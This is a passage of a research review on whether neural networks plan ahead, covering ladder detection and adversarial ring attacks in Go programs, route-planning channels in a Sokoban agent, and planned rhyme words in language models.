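with both values from the same player's point of view. In the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the network outputs. The right move contributes 12.8 points of this, because Leela gives it a probability of 16.9% on average and a winning chance of about 76% afterwards. An estimate of this kind averages over good and bad moves. It can stay near 40% in a won position if the policy puts only part of its probability on the winning move, however the network found that move. A fairer version of the reader's test would compare problems in which Leela gives the right move the same high probability.

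By the end of their exchange, the two sides were closer than the titles of their work suggest. The reader accepted that the data were compatible with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally contributes. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. These views fit the later findings that many positions share a mechanism that carries information back from future moves, that this mechanism depends on the shape of the line, and that a general preference for safety can outweigh it.

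The reader also proposed training Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of them. Stored patterns about good moves would help little there, but a general procedure for following sequences of moves should transfer. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network, but mostly because of things closer to pattern recognition, so a positive result might not settle their disagreement.

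## What is known about look-ahead in Go networks?

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in chess combinations that last only a few moves. Some forced sequences in Go run for dozens of moves, and even beginners can follow them in their heads. Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and stones don't move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

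In a ladder, the defender has a group with one liberty left. The defender extends onto that point, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. But if one of the defender's stones is already on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. Players call such a stone a ladder breaker.

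Adding or removing the breaker gives a natural matched pair of boards. They differ in one distant stone, which has little to do with the current fighting but decides how the chase ends. Like the altered chess puzzles, these are two versions of one position rather than paired trajectories.

### One channel and a distant stone

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, built 50 such pairs for Leela Zero, an open-source Go program distinct from the similarly named chess network. In every pair, Black was the attacker and had the next move. Without any search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925 when there was no breaker, equivalent to 39.7%, and −3.375 when there was one, equivalent to 3.4%. The network's output therefore depends on the distant stone even before any search.

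To find out where, Du patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and measured how much of the gap this closed:

effect = (log P_patched − log P_no breaker) / (log P_breaker − log P_no breaker)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it had the same effect as adding the stone. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers, which changes only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. By the formula, this lowers the ladder move's log probability to −2.88, so its probability falls from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the probability to about 27%.

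The rest of the mechanism is spread across many middle and late layers, each of which contributes a little to the final judgement. Du also traced 154 layer-channel combinations that help form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%.

### Reading the ladder or spotting a stone?

Go players call calculating moves ahead "reading", and it is doubtful that Leela Zero reads ladders, partly because its judgement forms so early. It is a convolutional network, in which each point exchanges information only with its neighbours, so information can travel at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder, and channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4. A ladder takes four moves to advance one point diagonally, so a chase to a breaker seven points away lasts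 nearly 30 moves. A network that worked through those moves in order would be unlikely to finish in four or five layers, but it could check the diagonal for a stone without working through them.

When Du removed the ladder by moving one black stone, the policy changed completely but channel 118 looked almost the same. The channel apparently signals a stone in a certain direction, whether or not a chase could reach it. Some other part of the network must recognise the ladder itself, and nobody has found out how.

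The network also judged ladders much less accurately when the starting position contained a shorter or longer stretch of ladder than usual, so Du's pairs use only two starting lengths. Du attributes this to players rarely playing ladders out, which makes long ones rare in the training games. A network that simulated the chase should, if anything, find a long ladder easier, because less of the chase remains. Each of the four diagonal directions also seems to have its own indicator channel. This is weaker evidence against simulation, since convolutional networks often learn separate detectors for rotated copies of the same pattern.

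The patching shows that Leela Zero's choice depends partly on a fact that may not matter for another 30 moves. But the evidence fits calculation less well than it fits a heuristic, similar to the pattern explanation for the knight sacrifice in chess. Du tested only the simplest breakers, single stones on the path. A harder test would add stones near the path that look like breakers but don't save the defender. Unlike a network that followed the chase, a detector for stones on the diagonal would often mistake them for breakers.

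Du also read out a policy after each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues later did in chess. The strongest moves begin to stand out by about layer 10, but the full policy doesn't resemble the final one until after layer 30. Sandmann and colleagues note that Du's analysis only measured how far the intermediate policies diverge from the final one. It is unknown whether Leela Zero's intermediate policies ever favor a right move that its final policy doesn't, as happens in the chess network.

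### Decoding Go concepts

In an earlier study, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 Go games with comments on the moves. They trained linear probes on the internal activations of two networks to predict which patterns were on the board and which Go terms the commentator used. One network was trained to imitate recorded games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by self-play. For the patterns, the average AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. For the terms, it was 0.68 and 0.70.

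One of the terms was "reading", which the probes predicted with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.70. This doesn't show that the networks calculate, because a probe only has to recognise the kind of position in which commentators mention calculation. The ladder label is also limited. It marks a point if that point is a group's only liberty and a stone there would give the group exactly two. This local rule ignores ladder breakers, so a probe could predict the label without any information about how the chase ends. Even so, ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to decode. Tomlin and colleagues show that Go concepts can be decoded from the networks, but they don't test for planning or make any claim about how the networks use this information.

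In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an extra output on top of frozen networks to predict whether the defender would escape a ladder. They used 1.66 million ladders from human games, half of which the defender escapes. The predictions were right 59% of the time with a purely convolutional network and 80% of the time with one that also had transformer layers, which let distant points exchange information directly. Unsure answers counted as wrong, so the chance level isn't exactly 50%.

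The 59% looks poor next to Leela Zero's results on Du's pairs, possibly because this network had a quarter as many layers and learned from human games, and because real ladders are messier than constructed ones. Du's clean contrast comes from a narrow set of positions.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, would be a poor choice for such experiments. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists the network's inputs, four of which concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and the fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary code computes these before the network runs. Finding the outcome of a ladder in KataGo's activations would therefore show only that the network had kept part of its input.

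Probing KataGo for the opponent's next move would have a related problem, because the network has an extra output trained to predict that move. The additional task improves training, but the program never uses the prediction to choose its own move. Wu also trained a version without the game-specific inputs to measure how much they help, and that version would be a better subject for Du's experiment.

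### Groups that close into a ring

A second kind of matched pair comes from a weakness in KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, although human amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large group that loops back and connects to itself, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

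For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. *Game analysis* describes a game in which the estimate fell from 91% to under 1%, then twice recovered to about 99% and collapsed again, all within 24 moves. More search helps less than expected. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

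Wu reports that editing the board to break the ring removes the error, even when the edit preserves the other tactical features and the stones inside the ring stay surrounded. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues present similar pairs of boards. They swapped the colours of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one point, so that the ring was complete on only one board. The edits did not change the best next moves or the life or death of any group, and they changed the score by at most one point. Yet in two of the three pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

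In the ladder pairs, the ladder breaker changes what will happen later. Here, breaking the ring changes the group's shape but not the best continuation. A network that evaluated the group by calculating the capture should give both boards nearly the same evaluation. KataGo doesn't, so its estimate in these positions must depend on the group's shape in a way that has little to do with the coming moves. That doesn't rule out look-ahead in other positions.

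Wang and colleagues subtracted the activations for one board from those for the other to find where the two cases separate. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards and a stone was changed, the channels showed nothing unusual, so it is unlikely that any small edit would produce the pattern. But the team didn't patch these channels, and the later network begins to diverge clearly from the original around layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an error that arises earlier.

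### Counting round a loop

Wu has proposed a mechanism and thinks the chance that it is broadly right is over 70%. Each point can only pass information to its neighbours, so a network might learn to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. A stone that receives a total of 3 from the east and touches one more liberty passes 4 to the west. This gives the right count in a chain with two ends, because the totals stop at the ends.

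When a liberty count is passed from stone to stone, it can keep going around a ring and count the same liberties again. Suppose twelve stones form a ring and each touches one liberty of its own. After 12 steps the running total is 12, which is correct, but after 24 steps it is 24. According to Wu, small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are very common in the training data. Large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

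A wrong count of liberties is unlikely to be the whole explanation. KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the exact count shortly before a capture, yet it often detects the danger only at the last move.

Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo by hand and found that they misjudge rings too. All of these programs are convolutional, so their architecture was a possible cause. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer. Even with 65,536 simulations per move, it lost 78% of games to an adversary that the team had trained further against it. Wu agrees, in the comments under *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, that this is still an attack on a ring. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, though a transformer could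 also learn to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour.

Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their mixed network. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the adversary succeeded in 24% of games against it, compared with 70% against the convolutional network. However, they used the original adversary, which beat the transformer of Tseng and colleagues in only 2.5% of games (with less search) before further training made it effective. The 24% may therefore be a poor guide to how well the mixed network would withstand an attack designed for it.

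Training on examples has also failed to produce a general solution. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. KataGo then beat the earlier adversaries but still lost to new ones that varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These variations make almost no difference to a human. The network seems to have learned a collection of special cases, as one would expect if it judges groups by familiar shapes.

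### No paired continuations yet

No published study has compared a Go network's activations along a preferred and a rejected line from the same position, as Schut and Poupart did in chess, or tested whether information about a particular later move influences the first move.

The closest work is on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of moves instead of relying on the rules. Given a position and a series of moves, MuZero produces a hidden state for each imagined position. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder that turns these hidden states back into boards. In Go on a 9 by 9 board, the imagined positions were accurate for the first few moves and blurry after 20, although training had covered only five steps. The study compares each imagined position with the real one at the same point in the same game, so it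 follows one line of play at a time.

MuZero would suit a paired design because it could predict ahead along two move sequences from the same position without receiving any of the later boards. Unlike in the chess studies, the difference in activations would then reflect only the model's predictions. That difference would still not show that the network had a plan, because an external search supplies the moves.

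Such a study would also need labels for which line is better. Husna and Müller (2025) compare KataGo's play in endgame puzzles, with and without search, against perfect solutions from an exact solver. They study its moves, not its activations, but solved endgames like these could supply the labels without relying on KataGo's own evaluation.

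## Can a Sokoban agent's plan be read from a single moment?

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right and must get every box onto a target square. Moving into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull a box, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box can also seal the only corridor to the rest of the level. Even a push that puts a box on a target can make the level unsolvable.

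Sokoban has no opponent, so what happens later depends only on the board and the agent's actions. That makes a plan easier to check than in chess or Go. Most of the research concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The usual version has three layers of 32 channels each, and a channel holds one number for every square of the board. Before each action, the network runs through its layers three times, and researchers call each run a tick. Because the network is recurrent, it can also continue an unfinished computation after it acts.

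The DRC learns from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure or a simulator of the game. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, lists the rewards as 10 points for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters on levels with four boxes. (The definition of a causally represented plan comes from a later version of the study.) The network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. A network without memory solved 97.9%, 59.4% and 26.2%, despite being more than twice as large.

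### A direction for every square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC of the same design and looked for two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The label for each fact is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could assign these labels only after an episode ended, since a label may depend on something the agent does dozens of steps later.

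The main probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at a square. It has 160 weights, far too few for it to solve the puzzle by itself. A matching baseline probe receives what the raw board shows at the same square.

The agent never revisits most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would often be right. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five values and averaged them. A probe that always answers "never" scores at most 0.2, because its F1 score for each of the other four values is zero.

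Probes on the activations far outperformed the baseline in all three layers. Widening the window from one square to a block of nine improved the baseline a lot but barely improved the activation probes. The network therefore seems to store what will happen on a square at that square's own position. In the study by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, a similar probe for push directions reached an F1 score of about 84%.

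### Watching a route take shape

If we draw the probe's prediction for each square as an arrow, the arrows mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. There are often mistakes, such as a missing arrow, and more of them are in the agent's own path than in the boxes' routes. The mistakes nearly always disappear as the episode continues.

Drawing the arrows again after every tick shows how a route develops. In levels that Bush and colleagues built for this purpose, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the arrows first show a short route that takes a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes start with routes to the same target, and one box is then rerouted to a different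 target.

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate particular behaviours. For a broader measurement, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks, which shows that the network commits to a route before it moves. The route could still be a poor one, because the scores only measure agreement with what the agent goes on to do.

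Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed to the shortcut in only three of five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

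When the agent was removed from the board, routes from boxes to targets still appeared in the probe's output, although in some levels they later vanished. These routes can't be predictions of the agent's later actions, so the probe must be decoding the result of a more general computation that connects boxes to targets. That result serves as a plan when there is an agent to carry it out.

### Making the agent take the long way

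To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. In one set of 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In another 200, it could push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short option. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one:

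g′ = g + w

Here *g* is the activation at a square and *w* is the probe's weight vector for the desired value. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Long walk, probe's vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe's vectors | Long push, random vectors |
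|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random control vectors succeeded in about 30% of cases in most conditions, though their results varied widely from one set to another. The probe's vectors did much better in almost every condition. Their weakest case was the long push in the first layer.

The researchers marked the short route as unused at every step of the episode, so the agent didn't have to remember an altered plan. When they only encouraged the long route, the agent succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for walking than for pushing.

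Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give two examples that come closer to a lasting change. In a level with two equally good paths, they edited the agent's walking directions at the first step only, and the agent followed the path they had chosen. In an almost empty level, they imposed a roundabout push route for four steps. The agent followed it until the edits stopped, then switched to a simpler route that the network had immediately computed. An imposed plan can therefore affect later actions, but the network also keeps revising it.

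### Channels that hold future pushes

A probe combines many channels into one answer. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Taufeeque and colleagues showed that a single channel is often enough. They examined all 96 channels of the DRC from the 2024 study. Twenty each represent box pushes in one direction. If a "push right" channel is strongly active on a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. Ten more do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 channels "path channels".

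Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels' memory reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the channels for box pushes, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Channels for the agent's moves scored 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The highest score, 99.7%, came from four channels that hold only the next action. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that the channels hold a plan, because any representation close enough to the output would score well.

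The evidence for a plan comes from how far ahead the channels predict. Some are most informative about roughly the next 10 steps, others about pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps away. This division lets the agent represent two pushes across the same square. For example, if one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down, the short-term "right" channel holds the first push and a long-term "down" channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the "down" signal moves into a short-term channel.

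### A corridor, square by square

The network's weights show how it builds a route. Take a corridor of seven squares in a row, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and the target on square 7. The box needs five pushes to the right, off squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In a simplified version of the network with a single "push right" channel, the activations could develop like this:

| Round | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
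|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, weights that respond to the picture of the board activate the box's square and the square next to the target. Extension kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, then copy activation from a square to its neighbour. One kernel copies it forward, from square 2 to square 3, and another copies it backward, from square 6 to square 5. In round 2, the forward and backward paths meet on square 4. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken four rounds.

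In another round, the path would extend onto squares 1 and 7. In the real network, negative signals from the board image and from channels that mark targets prevent this. Where a route has to turn, other kernels pass activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. These kernels are weaker than the ones for straight lines, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

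To turn the route into an action, the channels for the agent's moves copy it with a shift of one square, because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. In the corridor, they mark squares 1 to 5. Another group of channels selects the move marked on the agent's own square, "right", and spreads it over the whole board for the output layers to use. After the push, the new picture of the board cancels the completed part of the route.

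All five pushes are present in the activations after round 2, before the agent has made any of them. A researcher who stopped the network there could read off the whole solution.

### Dead ends and competing routes

Now suppose square 5 is a wall and the path from the box has already reached squares 2, 3 and 4, with an activation of 1 on each. The wall's square gets −1. If we follow only the backward kernel, with an invented weight of 0.9, square 4 drops to −0.9 in the next round, square 3 to −0.81 a round later, and square 2 to −0.73 in the round after that. This erases the bad route using the same kernel that would have extended a good route from the target.

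If the box could also go down from square 2, that option can now take over. On every square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, so the strongest one suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with two equally good routes. Both were visible at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

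They tested the pruning in a level where a growing route runs into a wall. When they made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They then repeated the edit at points in 512 levels where part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

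This mechanism may explain why the agent missed shortcuts in Bush and colleagues' experiments. Adding a wall produces negative activation that erases the old route, but removing a wall does not weaken a route that still works, so the old route keeps suppressing alternatives.

It also predicts that the network should fail on very long routes, because activation fades as it spreads. The network does fail on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 without further training.

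Whether this amounts to search depends on how the network chooses between routes. It usually takes the shorter one, as the penalty for each step would encourage. But the researchers found that the path channels don't record a route's length. A short route normally wins because its two ends meet sooner. They showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route. With three missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

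The network thus generates alternatives, drops those that hit obstacles and selects one of the rest. It does not seem to calculate a value for each complete route and then compare the values, which the stricter definition of search requires. In the 2024 study, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for signs that individual squares carry the values of different plans, and found none. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the path activations as similar to a value function, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal optimisation. That label requires a broad reading of "optimisation".

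They found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more DRCs they had trained separately. An automatic labelling method identified between 28 and 36 planning channels in each. Most of these networks also had the pattern of inhibition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, they checked channels and weights in these networks without running a full set of interventions, and all five networks share one architecture and one game. In the main network, 21 channels still have no clear function, and nobody has explained what determines when it switches from one box to another.

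### The same level with time to think

Running the same level twice, once normally and once with extra computation before the first action, gives a pair of episodes that start from the same board. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues did this by showing the DRC the opening position several times before letting it move. With six of these thinking steps, it solved 81.3% of 50,000 medium levels instead of 76.6%. Comparing the runs level by level shows that the average hides changes in both directions:

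| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but unsolved without them | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, but solved without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

In the levels the agent solved only with thinking time, it took longer to place the first three boxes but placed the fourth sooner. In one of these levels, the agent started with the right box when it had thinking time. Without thinking time, it first nudged a distant box and then went back for the right one, but by then another box could no longer reach its target.

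Bush and colleagues used corridors to find out what the agent does with the extra time. Each corridor has a target with a box next to it at the entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for a corridor of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. Longer corridors would take more time if the agent built a route backward from the far end at a steady speed, but not if it followed a fixed rule such as "don't block corridors". The decoded arrows showed the route growing backward, and the agent's first move changed once they reached the entrance.

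In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking time and the vast majority with it. Bush and colleagues then skipped the thinking time and added the missing arrows directly to the activations. At suitable layers and strengths, this also made the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. Comparing the paired runs showed that extra computation changes the outcome, and editing individual states identified which part of that computation was enough to change it.

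Activations in these pairs can differ while the boards are still identical, because one run has had more ticks. This is an advantage over the chess pairs, where the activations differ only once the boards do, because the difference can't come from boxes on different squares. It could still include traces of the delay unrelated to a plan, so a researcher would have to check which part corresponds to the route. The published comparisons rely on decoded routes and behaviour, and don't subtract one run's activations from the other's.

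### Does the agent pace to gain time?

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Half of these cycles begin by about the fourth step of a level. Perhaps the agent does this because it gives the network more ticks before it has to push a box.

To test this idea, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 cycles and replaced each cycle of *N* steps with *N* thinking steps. In 82.39% of cases, the agent did not start a new cycle during the next *N* steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result as 82.39% of the cycles disappearing. In at least 60% of levels, the game also went through exactly the same positions as it had after the original cycle, for at least 30 steps.

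In both runs, the agent stands on the same square of the same board. In one it begins to circle, and in the other, after some extra computation, it usually doesn't. So the circling depends on the network's internal state, not on the board alone. We would also need to know how often the agent would have started a second cycle after completing the original one. If it rarely circles twice in a row, a figure near 82% would be less remarkable.

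Decoded plans provide further evidence. During cycles, the probe's F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step, compared with 0.84 for steps at similar times in levels where the agent wasn't circling. But the agent may circle mostly in harder levels, where the initial plan is worse and has more room to improve.

The results are consistent with the idea that circling gives the network useful time, but they don't establish that it circles *in order to* gain time. The agent might instead wander because its unfinished plan doesn't yet produce a consistent direction, and extra thinking would remove that wandering too. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes, so there is little sign that the network represents its own circling. Training agents with different penalties per step could help separate the explanations,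 because circling that training has rewarded should become rarer as the penalty increases.

### The same route to a different object

A 2026 experiment studied an agent that plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects up to three coloured keys to open locks on the way to a gem. The experimenters built a T-shaped maze and replayed the same moves four times, each time with a different object at the end of the route (a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem).

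They averaged each channel over the whole maze and tracked the averages along the route. The four curves differed mainly in height and were almost parallel, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. So the network seemed to use the same channels for every object, but at different levels of activation.

This suggested changing the activations directly. In a maze with all four objects within reach, the agent normally went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of runs. Over complete episodes, some channels were strongly negative in regions the agent had yet to visit, and moved towards zero as it collected the objects there. Setting the activations in such a region to zero made the agent avoid it.

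The replays isolate the effect of the object well because position and movement are the same at every step, but they aren't paired trajectories in the strict sense, since the agent's actions never diverge. The object is also visible in the input throughout, so the gap between the curves may reflect that input rather than a plan. The interventions show that activation levels influence the choice of target, but not that the network represents the moves needed to reach it.

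### What one moment is enough for

The DRC's activations at a single moment encode pushes that the agent will make many steps later, and changing those activations changes its route in the way the labels predict. Poupart's claim that methods based on a single hidden state cannot interpret multi-step planning therefore does not hold for the DRC. The plan need not depend on memory either. The larger network without memory computes everything afresh from each board, and a probe on its activations predicted push directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, and with about 80% accuracy 50 steps in advance.

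Reading the plan was unusually easy here, though, because the network's channels line up with the squares of the board, and a direction for each square is an obvious format for a Sokoban plan. Bush and colleagues guessed that format before they trained their probes. A successful probe would be much harder to design for a network without such a layout, or for a task where nobody knows what form the plan takes.

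Among the paired episodes, the thinking-time runs showed that a more complete plan leads to better play, and the corridor levels showed how much computation the plan needs. But the arrows decoded from individual states were needed to show that the plan growing during the extra time was a route.

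## Do language models choose later words in advance?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. Because training mainly teaches the model to predict the next token, it may choose each word only when writing it. Or it may choose a later word in advance and then choose the words in between to lead to it.

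It is hard to tell whether a model has chosen a later word or only holds information that predicts it, because information that the model needs now often predicts later words too. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a representation of New York City helps the model write "New", but a probe could also use it to predict "York" and "City". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the more extreme example of a model that only counts in twos. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though counting requires no plan.

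### Several words in one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single activation reveals about later words. They copied GPT-J-6B's activation at the last token of a text into the same model's run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then continued with "New York City", the copied activation contained enough information to produce the name. The method worked best with a prompt they had optimised for the purpose, reaching just over 48% accuracy in predicting later tokens. A baseline that used only which tokens tend to follow each other scored 20.1% for the token after next.

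The experiment covered at most three tokens beyond the next one, in texts where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. When Pal and colleagues tested a later token, they also gave the model the correct tokens before it. To predict "City", for example, the model was given "New York" as well as the copied activation, and the baseline accounts for only part of the help from those two words.

Wilson Wu, Morris and Levine named two explanations for such results in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). In "pre-caching", the model computes something for later tokens that it doesn't need for the next one. Ordinary training can produce this because later positions read the activations at earlier ones, so an error on a later token also adjusts how the model processes earlier text. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens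 to be useful later too. A transformer trained on a synthetic dataset learned to pre-cache. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in small models, though pre-caching became more important in larger ones.

This distinction isn't quite the one between planning and improvising. Suppose a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". If a noun follows directly, then

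P(an) = Σ P(w), summed over all nouns *w* that begin with a vowel sound

If the noun after an article has a 70% chance of being "accountant" and a 30% chance of being "bookkeeper", the article should be "an" with a probability of 70%. A model that gets this right by working out the noun first is looking ahead, even though the information is useful immediately. A model could also store the sound of a rhyme for later without letting it affect any word before the last one in the line. So it matters both whether the model uses the information and which words the information affects.

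### Rabbit or habit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such information to choose several words. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They split the model's activations into features and found ones for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

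When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". They also inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only when applied at the line break.

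Inserting "green" shows that an activation at the line break can control the ending, but not that the model normally uses it that way. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it does, because the model had activated that feature on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model's weights are private, so later studies have used open models.

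### Fright and fear at the line break

Ma and Rui's experiment needs only two prompts that differ in the word that sets the rhyme. For example, one first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the other ends in "fear" instead. The other word pairs are doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, and grief/pain. Because the words in each pair have similar meanings, the lines differ mainly in what the next line should rhyme with.

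Like the altered chess puzzles, these are two versions of one input rather than paired trajectories. The activations can therefore already differ at the line break, and that difference can include anything the model has prepared for the second line.

Ma and Rui used 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. They removed the second lines, had each model write its own, and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from earlier activations. The rhyming word came on average about 8 tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting 8 tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on token frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better than such a guess in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and far better than probes on the words that followed. Their advantage over probes on the first word of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose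 from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

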